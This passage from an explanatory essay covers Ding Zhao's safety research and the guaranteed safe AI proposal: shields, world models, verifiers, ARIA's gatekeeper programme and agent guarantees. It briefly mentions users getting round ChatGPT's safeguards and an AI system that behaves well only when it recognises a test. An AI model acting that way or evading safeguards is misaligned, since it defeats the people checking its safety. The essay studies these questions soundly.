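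Their proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends a car to one of two junctions, where it can stop or drive into a wall. The acceptable crash probability is 50%, so a policy that crashes at only one junction is within the limit, but a policy that crashes at both is not. When the car arrives at one junction, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the other. Permitting the crash at both junctions would let some policy crash every time, but blocking it at either one would interfere with a policy that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that permit as much as they can while always keeping to the limit.

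All this assumes that the model is right. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show what it takes to drop part of that assumption. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample every action many times in every situation, using a simulator.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each possible outcome.
3. Find the highest probability of disaster that these intervals allow from each situation.
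4. Give the policy a risk budget, and permit only choices that keep the worst-case risk within what remains of it.

They proved that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit. In tests on three small simulated problems, including a version of Pac-Man, the shields kept risk within the limit. Shields that used the best estimate of each probability, with no interval around it, often exceeded the limit when data was scarce. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that the method could not build a shield.

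Ruling out rarer transitions takes much more data. A world with 100 situations and 4 actions has up to 40,000 transitions from one situation to another. Being 95% confident about all of them together requires far more confidence about each one, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 14. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took at most 20,000 samples of each action in each situation. A transition that never occurs in that many samples could still have a probability as high as 7 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 14 million samples of each action in each situation. The alternative is to assume in advance which transitions are impossible, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

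The model also has to divide everything relevant to safety into a finite number of situations. That is manageable for Pac-Man but hard for a street, where positions and speeds vary continuously and other people make decisions. The guaranteed safe AI proposal depends in the same way on what it calls a world model.

### The lab's current aims and Zhao's own statements

The CMU Safe AI Lab says on an undated web page that its mission is to "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale." The lab uses "generalist" to mean a system that can cope with environments that are new to it. Its two main application areas are transport and healthcare, and one of its students works on robots for acute care.

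Zhao and William Han, a PhD student in the lab, have worked on language models that interpret the heart's electrical signals. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (2025), which compares ways of presenting electrocardiograms to such models, cites two of their 2024 papers. One converts electrocardiograms into units that a language model can process, and the other represents recordings made inside the heart as text.

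Zhao's public statements are mostly about specific engineering problems and teaching. Before he left Michigan in 2018, he discussed accelerated evaluation on a podcast about whether it would take billions of road miles to show that automated vehicles are safe. At Carnegie Mellon he teaches a course, Trustworthy AI, on safety and generalisation in vehicles, robots and medical diagnosis. On his lab's page he gives a ten-year goal of training 10 future professors, 100 industry professionals and 1,000 students, and says he is 70%, 78% and 58.4% away from those targets, respectively.

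In October 2024, Zhao joined a street safety project with the City of Pittsburgh. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Safe AI for Safe Streets*, the US Department of Transportation awarded the city $1.3 million to study its streets and guide safety improvements by the end of 2026. The plan included a road safety audit, a street design manual and some quickly built changes. Zhao's team planned to use large language models to find the most dangerous intersections, then work with city officials to test new designs. The team also planned to use SafeBench.

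Zhao said that language models offered a scalable way to collect data and run simulations, and that more data would help the team include rare events and vulnerable road users. He also said that working with the city meant "guaranteeing real world impact", by which he meant that the work would be used, not that its safety was guaranteed.

Ranking intersections by crash rate is easier than estimating the rates themselves. If a simulator produces a tenth of the real number of crashes at every intersection, the ranking stays the same. But if it mainly misses crashes involving pedestrians, the intersections with the most people on foot will look safer than they are.

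## The guaranteed safe AI proposal, 2024 to 2026

A simulated crash rate depends on a traffic model, and a shield depends on a model of its surroundings. Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, developers would have to write down such assumptions, say which risks are acceptable, and show by proof or calculation that their AI system stays within those limits. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the proposal and argue that AI systems above some level of risk or capability should require such guarantees.

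Zhao had a supporting role as one of the paper's nine contributing authors. The lead authors are David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Joar Skalse, of Oxford University. Six others are core authors: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy. The paper names seven existing research agendas as central examples of the approach, none of them Zhao's.

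The paper also discusses the fear that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Zhao does not appear to have commented publicly on that risk or on the proposal outside the paper, so its claims are best read as joint ones rather than as his personal views.

### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

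In the paper's formal version, a policy π chooses actions on the basis of past observations. The world model m takes a situation and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1:

ψ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1].

For a car, this value could be the probability of finishing a trip without a collision. The verifier calculates or estimates it, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as 0.999999 or higher.

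The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. Suppose engineers know only that a pedestrian steps into the road at a certain crossing between 1% and 3% of the time. The model can include the whole range, and the guarantee must then hold for the worst value in it. The model can similarly represent human behaviour as a list of things people might do, without predicting which they will choose.

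Under the definition, the specification should also reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, so a simulator without pedestrians could not support a guarantee about pedestrian deaths.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

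| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
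| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
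| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

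They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Zhao's earlier methods help explain why. The paper does not rank these methods, so their placement here is an interpretation. Importance sampling fits level 6 because its estimate approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows. In the earlier example with two failure regions, getting close to the true probability took around 10²¹ runs, and any feasible number gave half the true risk.

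Deep-PrAE belongs around level 8. It needs only a finite number of runs, but it falls just short of level 9 because its upper bound depends on monotonicity and holds only with a stated confidence and a small tolerance. A level 9 bound always holds relative to the world model. Deep-PrAE's world model is the simulator, and its specification is the absence of a crash. The simulator in the driving experiment contained two cars, far fewer than a guarantee about real traffic would require.

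### The self-driving car example

One of the paper's eight examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores the car's behaviour and can take any suitable mathematical form, such as a cost to minimise or a limit on a probability. The world model is a set of scenarios that describe the car's own components, other road users, the weather and the layout of the road. Experts would write some parts of the model, and the car's designers would learn others from data.

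Suppose a car's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid hitting people, stay in lane, and arrive on time. If a fallen branch blocks the lane, the car may cross the line when the way is clear, but must wait if crossing would endanger a cyclist. The verifier would have to show that the car follows this order in every scenario in the model.

Suppose the world model covers dry and wet roads but not ice. Monitors in the car check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they detect ice, they hand control to a backup system. Switching the controller off in a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has its own, smaller specification. This might require only that the car stop without hitting anyone, not that it reach its destination. The backup's world model also assumes less about the surroundings.

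The design is sensible, but neither this example nor the other seven has an entry for a verifier. Two of the others, a household robot and a medical diagnosis system, match fields in which Zhao's lab works, though the paper does not identify who wrote them. Both are further from a guarantee than the car. The medical specification is precise diagnoses and effective treatment, a goal that somebody would still have to turn into mathematics, and the world model would be a model of the human body.

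### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide enough assurance. They mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. This is good evidence that testing misses faults, but not that a proof would have been feasible.

They also give the example of a car that drives a million miles safely, and say its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. "Probably" is weak here, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a clean record over that distance 37% of the time. Someone who started with no view about the failure rate would be only 63% confident that it was below one in a million. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes three million miles without a failure.

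More driving would fix that, but not the paper's main concern, which is that conditions change, for example if people start to drive more aggressively around automated cars. A guarantee based on a model of today's drivers would fail for the same reason. Its advantage is that its assumption about drivers is explicit, so regulators can challenge it and monitors can check it on the road.

The argument is strongest for an AI system that can recognise a test and behave well only then. A proof that covers every input would rule out this behaviour, which more tests of the same kind would not expose. Verifiers that run the system in a simulator, such as Deep-PrAE, are also limited in this way, because their results depend on the system behaving there as it would on the road.

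### Accuracy of the world model

Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model for the most serious risks. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens genetic sequences for potential harm. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating years of a human body's life. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body's initial state.

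The paper also proposes machines that cannot make certain known pathogens, an approach that would not require simulating a body. Omohundro made a related point in reply to Dickson, arguing that engineers do not need to verify every possible system because they can design systems to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for a lock or a DNA synthesiser with a list of banned products, but it does not help much with an unfamiliar virus.

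Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies of their own. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, that any other safety method also rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that if an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. The last reply is less convincing, because a safety guarantee has to cover every plan that would work, not just the one an attacker needs.

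The paper has a simple formula for how model errors accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001, this gives 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours.

Keeping the total risk over those three hours to one in a million would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, showing this from observation alone would take 30 billion steps without a model error. A car driving at 25 miles per hour would cover 208 million miles in that time, not far from the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a road test. The world model therefore does not remove the problem of measuring rare failures, at least if observation is the only evidence that the model is right.

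Engineers have other evidence, such as the physical limits on how fast a car can stop. A deliberately pessimistic model can also be inaccurate without underestimating the danger. Many errors do no harm, so the formula can greatly overstate the risk. The paper suggests limiting how long a system runs before it must be verified again. This keeps n small for each guarantee but does not reduce the risk over a car's lifetime.

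### Defining harm

A verifier also needs a mathematical definition of what to avoid. The paper concedes that this is difficult for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, for example, because harm depends on what people do with the advice and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure may work in ordinary cases but fail once an AI system optimises for it.

An appendix offers a starting point for defining harm. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation gets a default utility that represents what one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor's treatment leaves a patient at 0.6 when another would have left them at 0.9. The doctor has caused harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The definition is precise, but much of the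 disagreement about harm becomes disagreement about which default to choose.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. One of his results is that the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result counts against a general-purpose checker of meaning, but it does not rule out proofs about systems designed to be easy to check.

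Driving is easier to specify because engineers can define safety for the whole car. A collision is simple to define, even though nobody has a complete mathematical definition of a pedestrian's appearance. Even so, it is easy to promise too much. The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) defends provable safety using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. It originally said that if everyone followed the rules, cars would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. After a reader objected, the author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road. The revised guarantee is about blame, so a car can meet it and still hit someone.

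### Proofs about models and the physical world

Even with a good specification, a proof applies only to the system described in the model. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that its software would not fail from certain internal bugs. The proof did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches its proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects, and concludes that physical guarantees would need continuous inspections.

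Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist whom the paper thanks for feedback, raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that the three components only move the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer that engineers study the possible threats directly. He also thinks even small modern AI models are far too large for existing verification tools.

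The size objection applies to proofs about the whole neural network. The proposal also allows a verifier to check each action, while simpler verified code blocks anything unsafe. This approach avoids analysing the network but brings back the problem of shields that block too much.

The two sides disagree less about the gap between model and world than their language suggests. In a comment on the self-driving essay, the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich wrote that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because no system can perfectly measure its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. He suggested calling the goal "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author agreed and renamed the essay. Dietterich's phrase describes the proposal better than "guaranteed safe", which a reader could easily take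 as a promise about the world.

### ARIA's programme

The largest practical test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in funding. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. It aimed to build support for releasing powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

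Dalrymple cancelled a planned effort to train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and that other developers would soon produce many of the same abilities. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since replaced him as director, and he is now a technical adviser.

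In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan, Ammann (2026) says that £18 million has moved from AI training to tools for writing and checking proofs. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, such as cars and robots, though existing projects continue. Starting with software makes sense because a program's environment is much easier to describe exactly than a street. In an earlier American defence programme, verified software components also withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would leave the harder claim about physical systems largely untested.

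### Guarantees for language-model agents

Researchers are also trying to provide guarantees for agents, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check is enough, because the information needed becomes available at different times.

They use the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms, offer water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting. Before it sets off, one layer checks its plan against the instructions and the rules. A second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and might block a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls its movements as it goes. Each layer has a probability of working if the previous one has worked, and multiplying the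 three gives the probability for the whole system:

P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

If each probability is 99%, the robot is safe on 97% of its tasks. For a total risk of one in a million, each layer could fail only about once in three million tasks.

Existing tools mostly cover the first layer. Bensalem and colleagues report that one of these tools, Agent-C, made agents follow every rule about the order of their actions in retail and airline tests. They list estimating the probabilities as an open problem because an agent's runs are not independent and conditions drift after it enters service. Zhao's work on crash rates dealt with the same kind of estimation in a simpler setting.

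### Proofs written by AI

Researchers have made the most progress on the verifier. In a 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since solved research problems that had been open for decades. They have also written proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects a proof if any step is wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

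Proofs about a neural network that controls a physical system are harder to write out in full. Ammann sees promise in training a second network as a certificate. One type of certificate gives every situation a danger score of zero or more, so that the expected score never rises from one step to the next. If the score starts at one millionth and every crash has a score of at least 1, the probability of ever crashing is at most one in a million. Training finds a candidate, and a separate program checks that it has these properties. This could bound the probability of a rare crash without simulating any crashes, although the expected scores still depend on the probabilities in the world model.

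As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions. Suppose, for example, that a world model includes the assumption that a car's brakes always slow it by 8 m/s². At 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the car stops in 39 metres once it begins to brake, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it stops within 40. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 62.5 metres. The proof is still valid, because Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so people have to check whether the assumptions are true.
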